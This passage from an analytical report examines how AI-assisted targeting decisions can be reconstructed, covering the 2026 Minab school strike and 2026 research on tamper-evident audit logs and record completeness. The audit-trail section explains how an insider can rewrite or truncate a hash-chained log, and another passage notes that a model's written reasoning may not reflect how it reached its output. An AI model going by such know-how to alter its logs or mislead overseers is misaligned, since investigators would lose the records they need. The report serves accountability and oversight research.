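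The video from the front of the car could have misled the inquiry. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have avoided her. NTSB staff visited the road at the same time of night and found visibility much better than in the video. A police officer driving the same car slowly could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. A targeting inquiry could make the opposite mistake and overestimate what a military officer saw, if it studied an image at full resolution when the officer had seen only a small, compressed version.

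Investigators could also check Uber's data against records from Volvo's own equipment, which covered much of the same information about the car's movement. The two sets agreed. Uber then simulated the crash with software from six months later, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is evidence that a fix was possible, although Uber ran the test itself and the result does not explain the old software's labels.

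### When the company has the only key

Uber gave investigators its data and helped them read it, but other companies may be less forthcoming. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The police had the car's computer but relied on Tesla to read it. In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it could not find the detailed crash data. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the computer, as The Washington Post reported in August 2025. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla eventually found that copy on its servers and denied hiding it deliberately. A federal jury held the company one-third responsible, and its share of the damages came to about $243 million.

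A military that owned the servers holding a targeting log could still be in the same position as the Florida police if only the supplier could decode the files. It would need to have the file formats and decoding software before any dispute began.

### Logs and testimony compared

The machine records were most useful for establishing what instruments can measure, such as altitude, speed and the time of a button press. To learn why people had believed something false, investigators relied mainly on interviews, training practices and old test reports. The reasons for a false belief matter in law because a court judges an attacker by what was reasonable to believe at the time. The *Vincennes* tapes prove that the airliner was climbing, but the evidence that the captain heard it was descending comes from witnesses. The laboratory studies of memory suggest that those witnesses may have been sincere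 but wrong.

Testimony that contradicts a log can still be worth following up. The F-14 code described in testimony was not on the tapes, but Fogarty pursued it and found that the query device did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. He recommended that the Navy look into changing this.

### What carries over to newer systems

Much of what worked in these inquiries would also work for machine-learning systems. Software can timestamp and save each intermediate output, as Uber's did, along with the raw inputs. In the warehouse case, an investigator could then see whether the classifier had switched between "warehouse" and another label before the officer looked. A force can also record what appeared on every screen, including the commander's, and give someone else custody of a copy of the log immediately after a strike.

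Investigators could explain Patriot's mistake by comparing the criteria people had written for it with the Tornado's flight path. A trained classifier has no such list of criteria, so its mistakes are harder to explain. Uber's system used both written rules and a trained classifier. Programmers had written the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and the NTSB could explain its effect precisely, but the log did not record why the system chose the labels it gave her.

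A language model's output would be even harder to analyse. Uber's software had only four labels, so its changes of label fit in a small table. A model summarising a target folder can use any wording, and an investigator could easily miss a change from "possible depot" to "depot" between two drafts. If the model also wrote out its reasoning, the file would seem to contain the explanation that Uber's log lacked, but that explanation might not reflect how the model produced its summary.

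Many military judgments also cannot be checked against a measurement. Radar could establish that the crew were wrong about the airliner's altitude, but no instrument measures whether a building is a military objective. The events in these four cases took between a few seconds and eight hours, whereas the warehouse decision began with a database entry eleven years before the strike, so its records could be spread across several organisations.

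## The Minab school strike: what has and has not been reconstructed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and US target data still listed it as military. The case closely resembles the hypothetical warehouse, but the several US agencies that hold the records have published almost nothing. Outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, witnesses and anonymous officials.

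The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. No other country in the war uses Tomahawks.

### The dead, the hour and the missiles

Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* gave an earlier, higher figure of at least 175, citing Iranian state media. Airwars counts a name from an official list only if independent sources support it, and at one stage it had matched 152 of the prosecutor's 156. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives Airwars' upper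 estimate as 168, so the true number is probably between 156 and 168.

Many reports still use the early label "girls' school", although 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys. The target data also retained an early label.

Accounts also differ on the time of the strike and the number of missiles. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., but an injured teacher remembered the first missile at about 11:16, and a father told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when it was hit. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three hitting the compound. The Navy's launch records could presumably settle both questions.

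### How a naval building became a school

The building's history is the best-documented part of the case, because anyone who obtains the satellite images can check the findings. The Times found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Post, working with experts, dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

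Bloomberg published its own investigation in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation at length. According to that summary, a 2018 image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

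The school was also visible online, and Reuters (2026) found archived copies of its website. It is still unclear when the school opened, but it had been there for years before the war.

### The analyst's note of 2019

A US official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had noticed the change and identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this was not widely enough known among the military staffs and agencies involved. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the information got lost because the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database.

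Erfan attributes the same finding to Bloomberg, but this is probably not separate confirmation. The Decoder's summary mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have been carrying Bloomberg's reporting. The AP's official seems to be a separate source, though all of these accounts may come from people who know the same inquiry.

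The two accounts also differ on what the analyst noticed. The AP's official describes an analyst who recognised a school, whereas The Decoder describes one who flagged changes at the site. Nobody has published the wording of the analyst's note. The wording matters because a note that said "school" should have stopped the strike, while one about new walls would have given a later reader only a clue.

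The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM) was probably responsible for this building's entry. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. No report has identified the reviewers or said whether the 2019 analyst sent the responsible organisation a proposed correction.

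Outdated imagery may not fully explain the strike. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the walls, entrances and play area had appeared, and an attentive analyst could have recognised the school in it.

### The warnings and the strike list

In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, writes that the targets were put on the strike list anyway. In a second CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites two sources who said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

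Cohen places the warnings in "critical databases", which suggests automatic alerts. In that case the software may have logged who saw each alert and who dismissed it. It is also unclear whether any warning concerned this building. A general warning about old entries would show that commanders knew the list was unreliable, but not that anyone had doubts about the site in Minab. That difference would matter to a court deciding what a commander knew.

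Accounts of the listing conflict. One person told the Post that the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area, but could not say whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. The Times, relying on people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target and that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from that data. The Times' account is the best supported of the three, and it implies that the missiles hit the building officers had aimed them at.

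Several checks could have caught the error. CENTCOM officers are supposed to check what the DIA sends them, and intelligence officers are supposed to update old data with recent imagery. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. That account comes from former officers describing normal practice, none of whom witnessed a review of this target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether CENTCOM asked for the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign.

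### The inquiry and its unpublished report

According to Cohen, analysts had completed the first two stages of a damage assessment within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in public. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces that claim to an early intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which officials had dismissed almost immediately.

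A formal investigation began in March, under a general from outside CENTCOM whom the Pentagon has not named. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. But Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM then "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers read them, while its commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

The general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One source told Cohen that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president and the agency's director lost his job. A US official said instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the agencies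 that normally carry it out might have had a role in the strike. It makes sense to keep them from judging their own work, but the third stage would also have gathered in one place the images that existed before the strike, and the public cannot tell whether the investigators did this.

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reviewed the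 campaign. Members of Congress from both parties have asked for the findings.

In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran separately found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Crust News, which is strongly critical of the administration. The mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and held that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence", which matters because carelessness alone is usually not enough for a war crime. A criminal court would apply a much higher standard than "reasonable grounds", and the inquiry's interviews and the target folder would bear directly on what individual officers knew. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

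### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

This inquiry considered AI, unlike the earlier US assessments that Airwars reviewed. The Times reported in March that officials had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Their conclusion is unpublished, and the public accounts differ. Amnesty International USA, which has called for the findings to be released, also pointed to comments by Anthropic's chief executive about Claude, which was then part of Maven.

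| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | AI's part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Officials, to The New York Times | New technology was unlikely to be the cause; a common human error was likelier |
| 11 March | People familiar with the campaign, to The Washington Post | Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them |
| 18 March | Former officers and people familiar with the bombing, to Albergotti | People failed to notice changes in satellite images, and missed or did not record public information about the school |
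| June | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to Bloomberg, cited by Amnesty International USA | Amodei did not know whether or how US forces had used Claude to select targets in Iran |
| September | Officials involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg, summarised by Erfan | Overreliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts |
| September | Palantir, to Bloomberg, summarised by Erfan | There was no evidence that its software was at fault |

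The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to, because relying too much on software is itself a human error. The officials in the March account also spoke less than two weeks after the strike, when investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached CENTCOM.

Other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account under headlines that make a stronger claim. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI. A French technology site used the headline *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, in which Pentagon investigators call Palantir's AI the origin of the strike. Both articles list AI as one of several contributing causes. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, even this more careful version rests on officials' descriptions of that report.

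"Overreliance" apparently covered two things. Maven let staff compile and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM personnel also reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it raised no flag for Minab. If they did expect this, they made an error of omission like the warehouse officer's, treating the lack of an alert as a sign that the intelligence had been checked.

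Maven's manuals, training courses and contract should show whether it was supposed to do such checks. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If staff had been told this, they were careless to expect the checks. If a course or sales presentation had led them to believe otherwise, whoever approved it bears much of the responsibility.

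CNN's reporting complicates this account, since alerts about old intelligence evidently existed somewhere and commanders bypassed them. The two reports could both be true if senior officers dismissed a general warning about the list, while staff who never saw that warning waited for Maven to flag individual problems. A log of the alerts and their recipients would show whether this happened.

### What Claude may have done

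Accounts of what Claude did are even less consistent. The Decoder states that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that forces were using Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists.

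Some of this may be a difference in vocabulary, as with the "points of interest" that US officers passed to Ukraine. But the denial to Channel 4 News does not fit well with Amodei's later statement. If Anthropic's chief executive does not know how the military used Claude, someone close to the company is unlikely to know what happened to this folder, though they may know what the product was designed to do.

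A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list. The United States had spent decades preparing for a possible war with Iran. If the official is right, no AI system discovered the school and proposed it as a new target. Maven may still have supplied its coordinates or moved it up the list, and Claude may have summarised documents about it. No public evidence shows that either did.

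Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a search of the internet or a closer comparison of images would have exposed it. That is plausible if the system had access to those sources and instructions to check them, but a system that read only the old database entry would have repeated the mistake. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures don't settle the question, because they measure how well objects in images are recognised. The building at Minab was where the data placed it, and the mistake was about who was using it.

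### How much of the failure needed no AI

Almost all of the known failure can be explained without AI. An analyst's note was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The organisation responsible for the entry left it unchanged for years. According to the Times, Iran's navy was a low priority for the DIA during that time. Commanders bypassed warnings, and the planned checks either did not happen or did not work.

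The same kind of mistake has happened before. In 1999 the CIA wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021.

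Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the error. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If comparing a target with a recent image takes ten minutes, ten people would have needed about 17 hours each to check the first day's 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed about 167 hours.

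The no-strike list was also out of date, according to Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre. He told the AP that this was well known and that the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the list.

AI matters to the explanation mainly because it made planning faster. Leaders ordered a very large opening attack, and without Maven the available staff might not have been able to prepare it in time. A smaller target list would have left more time to review each building, but it might not have saved the school, since people had already had seven years to act on the analyst's note.

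Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, an explanation that no log of the strike would contain.

### The steps that are still missing

Steps in the reconstruction are missing mostly because people did not make, did not connect or have not released ordinary records. None of the failures reported so far is a case of a reason hidden inside a neural network.

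| What the public does not know | Why it is missing | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of the 2019 note, and who read it | The tool was not linked to the target database, and the note is unpublished | The tool's own files, and the analyst |
| Who dismissed the warnings, and whether any concerned Minab | The military has not released its records | Logs of the alerts, and the interviews from March |
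| Whether anyone looked at a recent image before the strike | Possibly nobody did, in the rush to prepare targets | Access logs at CENTCOM and the imagery agency |
| What Maven displayed for the building, and how it ranked it | The records are probably classified, if anyone saved them | Maven's logs and saved screens |
| Whether Claude read or summarised anything about the building | Nobody has disclosed what the model received | The saved prompts, documents and outputs |

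A model's reasoning could matter only in the last two rows. If the target folder had contained the 2019 note and Claude had left it out of a summary, an investigator would want to know why, and would face the difficulties of testing a model that has since left service. But public reports suggest that the note never reached the people developing targets, so it may never have reached the model either. An investigator would first need to establish which documents the software received, which requires no interpretability research.

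Until those records appear, each organisation can shift responsibility to another. Palantir denies responsibility for the data. Asked about its databases, the DIA said its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. According to Amnesty, Amodei pointed to the human who makes the final decision. The Pentagon has declined to comment while its investigation continues.

### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

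CENTCOM changed its procedures before publication. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

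Palantir described the new functions to Bloomberg as a way to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and catch errors that human reviewers had missed. Erfan treats them as a fix for the gap that the investigators found. Their addition suggests that Maven had no such check in February, or only a weaker one, but adding a safeguard after an accident does not prove that the earlier design was at fault.

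The changes address the weakness that staff reportedly misunderstood, but they leave the database largely as it was. Maven still cannot correct entries in the authoritative databases, so someone at the responsible organisation has to act on each flag. Commanders can also bypass the new alerts, as they reportedly did the old ones. None of the published accounts covers whether Maven records who dismissed an alert and why, the information an investigator would most need after another such strike.

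Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing tasks. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. The additions to Maven suggest that such features were feasible and that nobody had made them a priority before Minab.

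The updates could also make a re-run misleading. The current version of Maven might flag the school immediately. That would be reassuring about future strikes, but it would not show what CENTCOM's staff saw on their screens before this one.

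## Tests of records designed for reconstruction

An inquiry like the one into Minab depends on ordinary records. Engineers have designed other records that should make a decision easier to reconstruct, and several of them published tests of these designs in 2026. The tests used civilian software, invented examples and a simulated robot, so nobody has yet shown how well the designs would help an inquiry into a real strike.

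### What to put in the record

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a template for recording one automated decision, such as whether to block a suspicious payment. The record lists each input with its source and version, the age of the oldest input, and any known problems with the data. It also includes the model's version and confidence, the alternatives, any earlier decisions by other systems that fed into this one, and the time of the decision. When a person overrides the software, the record must identify that person and give both outputs and the reason for the override. An optional field holds the time between the software's output and the person's action.

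The template requires less of people who agree with the software. An officer who accepts a recommendation has to give a reason only if the software records the approval as a separate human decision. A military that adopted the template would need to make that separate record compulsory, since inquiries usually concern strikes that somebody approved.

There is also no field for what appeared on the screen. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a framework for analysts who use AI to investigate threats to computer systems, recommends keeping the material the software retrieved, the software's explanation and the analyst's final verdict. A targeting record would also need a copy of the screen and a log of which files the officer opened and how long each stayed open.

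Commanders sometimes have good reasons to skip a check. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a waiver entry for such cases. It records who set the check aside, why, and within what limits. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, and waiver entries would have shown investigators who did so and why.

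The record must also tie each approval to exactly what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. But the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The separate server that issues these permissions never issued one for this email, so this single email disproves the firm's claim despite the user's click.

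A targeting officer's click should likewise approve only one set of coordinates, one weapon and one version of the target folder. Otherwise, the approval would still apply if somebody changed the folder afterwards. Zhao's method also shows that an auditor would need a complete list of strikes to support a claim such as "a person approved every strike", because one strike without an approval would disprove it. The list would have to come from a source other than the targeting software, such as the weapon-release logs of ships and aircraft.

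### Chained entries

People may be tempted to edit a record after a mistaken strike. Many of the new designs guard against this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

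If somebody changes the officer's stated reason in entry 41, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the change. Giving entry 41 a new hash doesn't hide the change, because the program used the old hash to calculate the hash of entry 42. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), researchers altered, deleted, swapped or forged entries in 500 trials, and the software detected every attempt. Their log also used a secret key, which the simulated attacker did not have.

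An insider who controls the whole log is harder to stop. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that such a person can rewrite its log from any point and recalculate every later hash. They can also cut off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The usual defence is to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the organisation. This works well for secret material because the hash does not reveal the log's contents.

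An intact chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. If the targeting software wrongly logs that an officer opened the folder, the chain will preserve that error. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects the events it receives but does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it. Zhao therefore wants auditors to check completeness separately by comparing the log with a record that the AI agent does not write, though this comparison cannot reveal an event missing from both.

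*Hearsay* (2026) describes how such a comparison can work. A separate program logs every request that reaches the model and every reply. Anything in this outside log but missing from the system's own record is an omission, and anything that appears only in the system's record is an invention or a rewrite. Software has to make the comparison, because examiners who received both logs did no better than those who had only the system's record. The outside log can establish that a model wrote "fresh imagery confirms military activity", but not that the claim was true.

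### Repeating a decision and judging it

In a second paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) distinguishes between replaying a decision and evaluating it. A replay needs the same model and inputs, and tests whether they produce the same output. Evaluating the decision means judging whether the process was appropriate, including whether the right data was available, the model suited the task and the conditions for a human override were met. Many logs contain enough information for a replay but not for an evaluation.

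An investigator with the three inputs and their weights can recalculate the warehouse's ranking score of 0.91 and confirm that the software did its arithmetic correctly. To judge the process, the investigator has to ask why the software gave an eleven-year-old database entry a value of 0.95, and whether anybody had a duty to recheck that entry.

A record can also accurately show everything the system received but omit what it should have received. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note was reportedly in a tool with no link to the target database. Even a flawless log of the targeting software would not have included the note, and an investigator who read only that log might have concluded that nobody had noticed the change.

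Solozobov's first paper describes a prototype battle-management system, designed for the US Space Force's SDA TAP Lab, that addresses part of this problem. Each message includes references to the messages it drew on, so an operator can trace a wrong recommendation back to the faulty model or input. But this works only if every program uses the same message system, so the references would not cover a separate tool like the one at Minab.

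### A library for audit trails

Ojewale and colleagues built a small program library to test whether developers could add an audit trail to ordinary language-model software. The library records training runs, deployments, requests to the model and human approvals in a single hash-chained file. Developers can add it to a training program with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can enter an approval or waiver without touching the main software.

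This shows that the idea is practical, but Ojewale and colleagues did not test whether the file helps anyone investigate. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Reviewers could look up which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved it, but they would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail gives the order of events, not their causes.

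The library's default settings would also be a poor choice for targeting. To protect privacy, the library stores hashes of requests and answers, with at most a short preview of the text. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a prompt is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from it.

### Six questions for an auditor

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) used ten decisions based on real policies for managing servers to compare what an auditor could learn from each of two kinds of record alone. One kind comes from Brain API, software that receives a goal, rejects the options that break a policy, picks the best of the rest and records the choice. The other, an admission log, comes from software that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer system at a time.

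| Auditor's question | Decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an acceptable alternative? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The decision record did better by six to two, but Chernov wrote the questions, and the admission software never receives any alternatives to log. The comparison is still relevant to targeting, because a log of approvals and rejections would also omit alternatives, and an investigator could not learn from it whether the staff had a less harmful option.

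On the last and most demanding question, the auditor could derive all ten decisions again. But this only required using the scores in the record to pick the highest-scoring option that had passed the policy check. It would have worked just as well if the scores had come from false data. The record also left out the conditions at the time of the decision, which Chernov's own definition of a complete record includes. A record can therefore get full marks on these questions and still be incomplete.

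### The simulated robot

In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) tested a record-keeping system called TRACE on a simulated robot that moved among pedestrians and forklifts. The robot made 100 decisions in each of five situations. For each decision, the software logged the action, the alternatives, the reason, the chain of evidence back to the sensors, and what would have changed the decision. For example, the robot stopped when a worker came within 1.5 metres, and the log showed that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

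Temel made parts of the record-keeping fail at random, then counted a decision as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and the reason. The paper reports a result of 98.1 per cent, but also 23 failures out of 500, which would make it 95.4 per cent. The 98.1 per cent is the average of the scores for the five situations tested. One of those scores is 96.6 per cent, which is impossible if each of 100 decisions either passes or fails.

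The lower figure is more believable. Temel set a 2 per cent chance that the software would cut off the reason and a 2.5 per cent chance that it would fail to work out in time what would have changed the decision. Together these should spoil about 4.5 per cent of records (1 − 0.98 × 0.975), or about 22 out of 500.

This also means the result mostly reflects the failure rates Temel chose. Temel acknowledges that no investigator tried to reconstruct anything from the logs. Temel also estimated the scores of rival methods instead of running the methods. The robot chose its actions by explicit rules about distance and risk, so its software could log the real reason for each action. A language model that recommends a strike has no such rules to log.

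*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) describes an unrelated system with the same name, a template for recording an AI system's claims, the evidence for each, what is missing and the verdict. Chang and Chang illustrate it with an invented flood rescue but have not tested it. Their most useful idea for targeting is a rule that the system may not clear a plan without a record that includes a verdict. Under a similar rule, the warehouse could not have gone forward as a target until somebody had rechecked the old entry or signed a waiver.

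### A record for the warehouse

Here is what a full record of the warehouse decision might contain, with invented details added where the original case has none.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Database entry | "Army supply depot", eleven years old, original source unknown, never rechecked |
| Satellite image | Taken at 06:10 today, original file saved |
| Target folder | Version 7, all 40 pages saved, including the report of the food distributor's lease |
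| Models | Exact versions of the classifier, ranking software and language model, with the full prompt and settings |
| Outputs | "Warehouse", 0.88; ranking score, 0.91; four-line summary |
| Alternatives | All lower-ranked nominations, with their scores |
| Screen | Saved copy with the image, label, score and summary, but no date for the database entry |
| Officer's actions | Opened the nomination at 09:14 and approved it at 09:16; did not enlarge the image or open the folder |
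| Warnings, overrides and objections | None |
| Stated reason | "Fresh imagery confirms military activity" |
| Scope of the approval | This building, this weapon, version 7 of the folder |
| Protection | Hash chain, with the latest hash sent to an outside inspector every minute |

An investigator could settle some questions with this record in an afternoon, while others would need evidence from elsewhere.

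| Investigator's question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
| Where did the label "military supply depot" come from? | Yes: the old database entry |
| How much did that entry add to the score? | Yes: 0.285 of about 0.91 |
| Could the officer have learned of the lease? | Yes: the report was in the folder, which the officer did not open |
| Has anyone altered the record since? | Yes, by comparing it with the inspector's hashes |
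| Did anybody doubt the target? | Partly: the analyst's spoken remark about the trucks is missing |
| Why did the model leave the lease out of its summary? | No, but the saved model and prompt make experiments possible |
| Did the stated reason really persuade the officer? | No |
| Was two minutes long enough? | No: this also depends on the officer's orders, workload and training |
| Was the army using the building that morning? | No |

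The stated reason repeats a line of the model's summary word for word. The officer may have relied on the summary, or may have copied the line because it was the quickest way to fill in the box. In a different case, the same kind of record could protect an officer by showing that nothing in the folder had contradicted the database entry.

### Storage, delay and secrecy

Storing the text of these records is a minor obstacle. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes, so records for 1,000 targets would need at most 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Even the 6,000 options that planning software produced in an hour during the Air Force's trials would fit in 120 megabytes. Images and video need far more space, as do machines that make decisions constantly. Temel's robot, at ten decisions a second, would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day.

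The software causes little delay either. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, yet one processor core handled about 44,600 events a second. But if an officer needs 30 seconds to write each reason, 1,000 approvals will take more than eight hours of staff time. That seems a modest burden for a planned campaign, but 30 seconds could matter when a missile launcher is about to move.

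Solozobov suggests keeping full records only for high-stakes or unusual decisions, and shorter ones for the rest. Each record includes its level of detail, so an investigator can tell whether missing information was deliberately left out or lost. In targeting, every approval is high-stakes, so all of them would need full records. A force could let the officer dictate the reason for each approval to transcription software, which would take only a few seconds.

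Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a complete record puts sources, coordinates and a system's weaknesses in one place and would be extremely valuable to an enemy. Solozobov recommends encrypting sensitive inputs and giving the keys to a trusted custodian. Ojewale and colleagues would also log every inspection of the evidence. The law still has to specify who may demand to read the record.

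### Reasons written for the file

A compulsory reason can easily become a formality. Solozobov concedes that the template could decay like other paperwork, with people filling in the fields to satisfy an auditor. A reader cannot tell from the record whether a review was careful or perfunctory. A very short time before approval is a warning sign, but a long one may only mean that the officer stepped away.

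An investigator can learn more from patterns across many records than from a single record. If an officer gave the same reason for 300 approvals in a row, the reason probably meant little. The software could also stop people from pasting the model's words into the box, though they could soon learn to paraphrase. Recording every remark in a permanent file might also keep an analyst from mentioning a doubt to a colleague. None of the 2026 tests measured how people behave when they know that an investigator may read their reasons.

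The hardest objection to answer is that a force could record everything except why the model produced its output. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a pilot that compared six log formats for AI agents, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The pilot checked each format for seven items, such as the inputs, the authorisation and the action. The formats scored between 42.9 and 85.7 per cent, the equivalent of three to six items. All six recorded the action, but none gave access to the model's reasoning. The pilot used only one hand-made example per format, so it is a poor basis for ranking the companies.

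Storing the model's written reasoning would add an explanation of its output to the record, but that explanation might not reflect how the model produced the output. The saved inputs and model version are more useful because an investigator can use them to rerun the model and test how changing the inputs affects the output, if the force still has a working copy of the model.

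## Rules on keeping records and letting others see them

A force could create the full warehouse record and still delete it after a month, or withhold it from every outside inquiry. Governments have written a good deal of policy on military AI since 2020, but very little of it covers what staff must save when a system helps them choose a target. Most of it covers how developers build and test the system.

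### National and alliance policies

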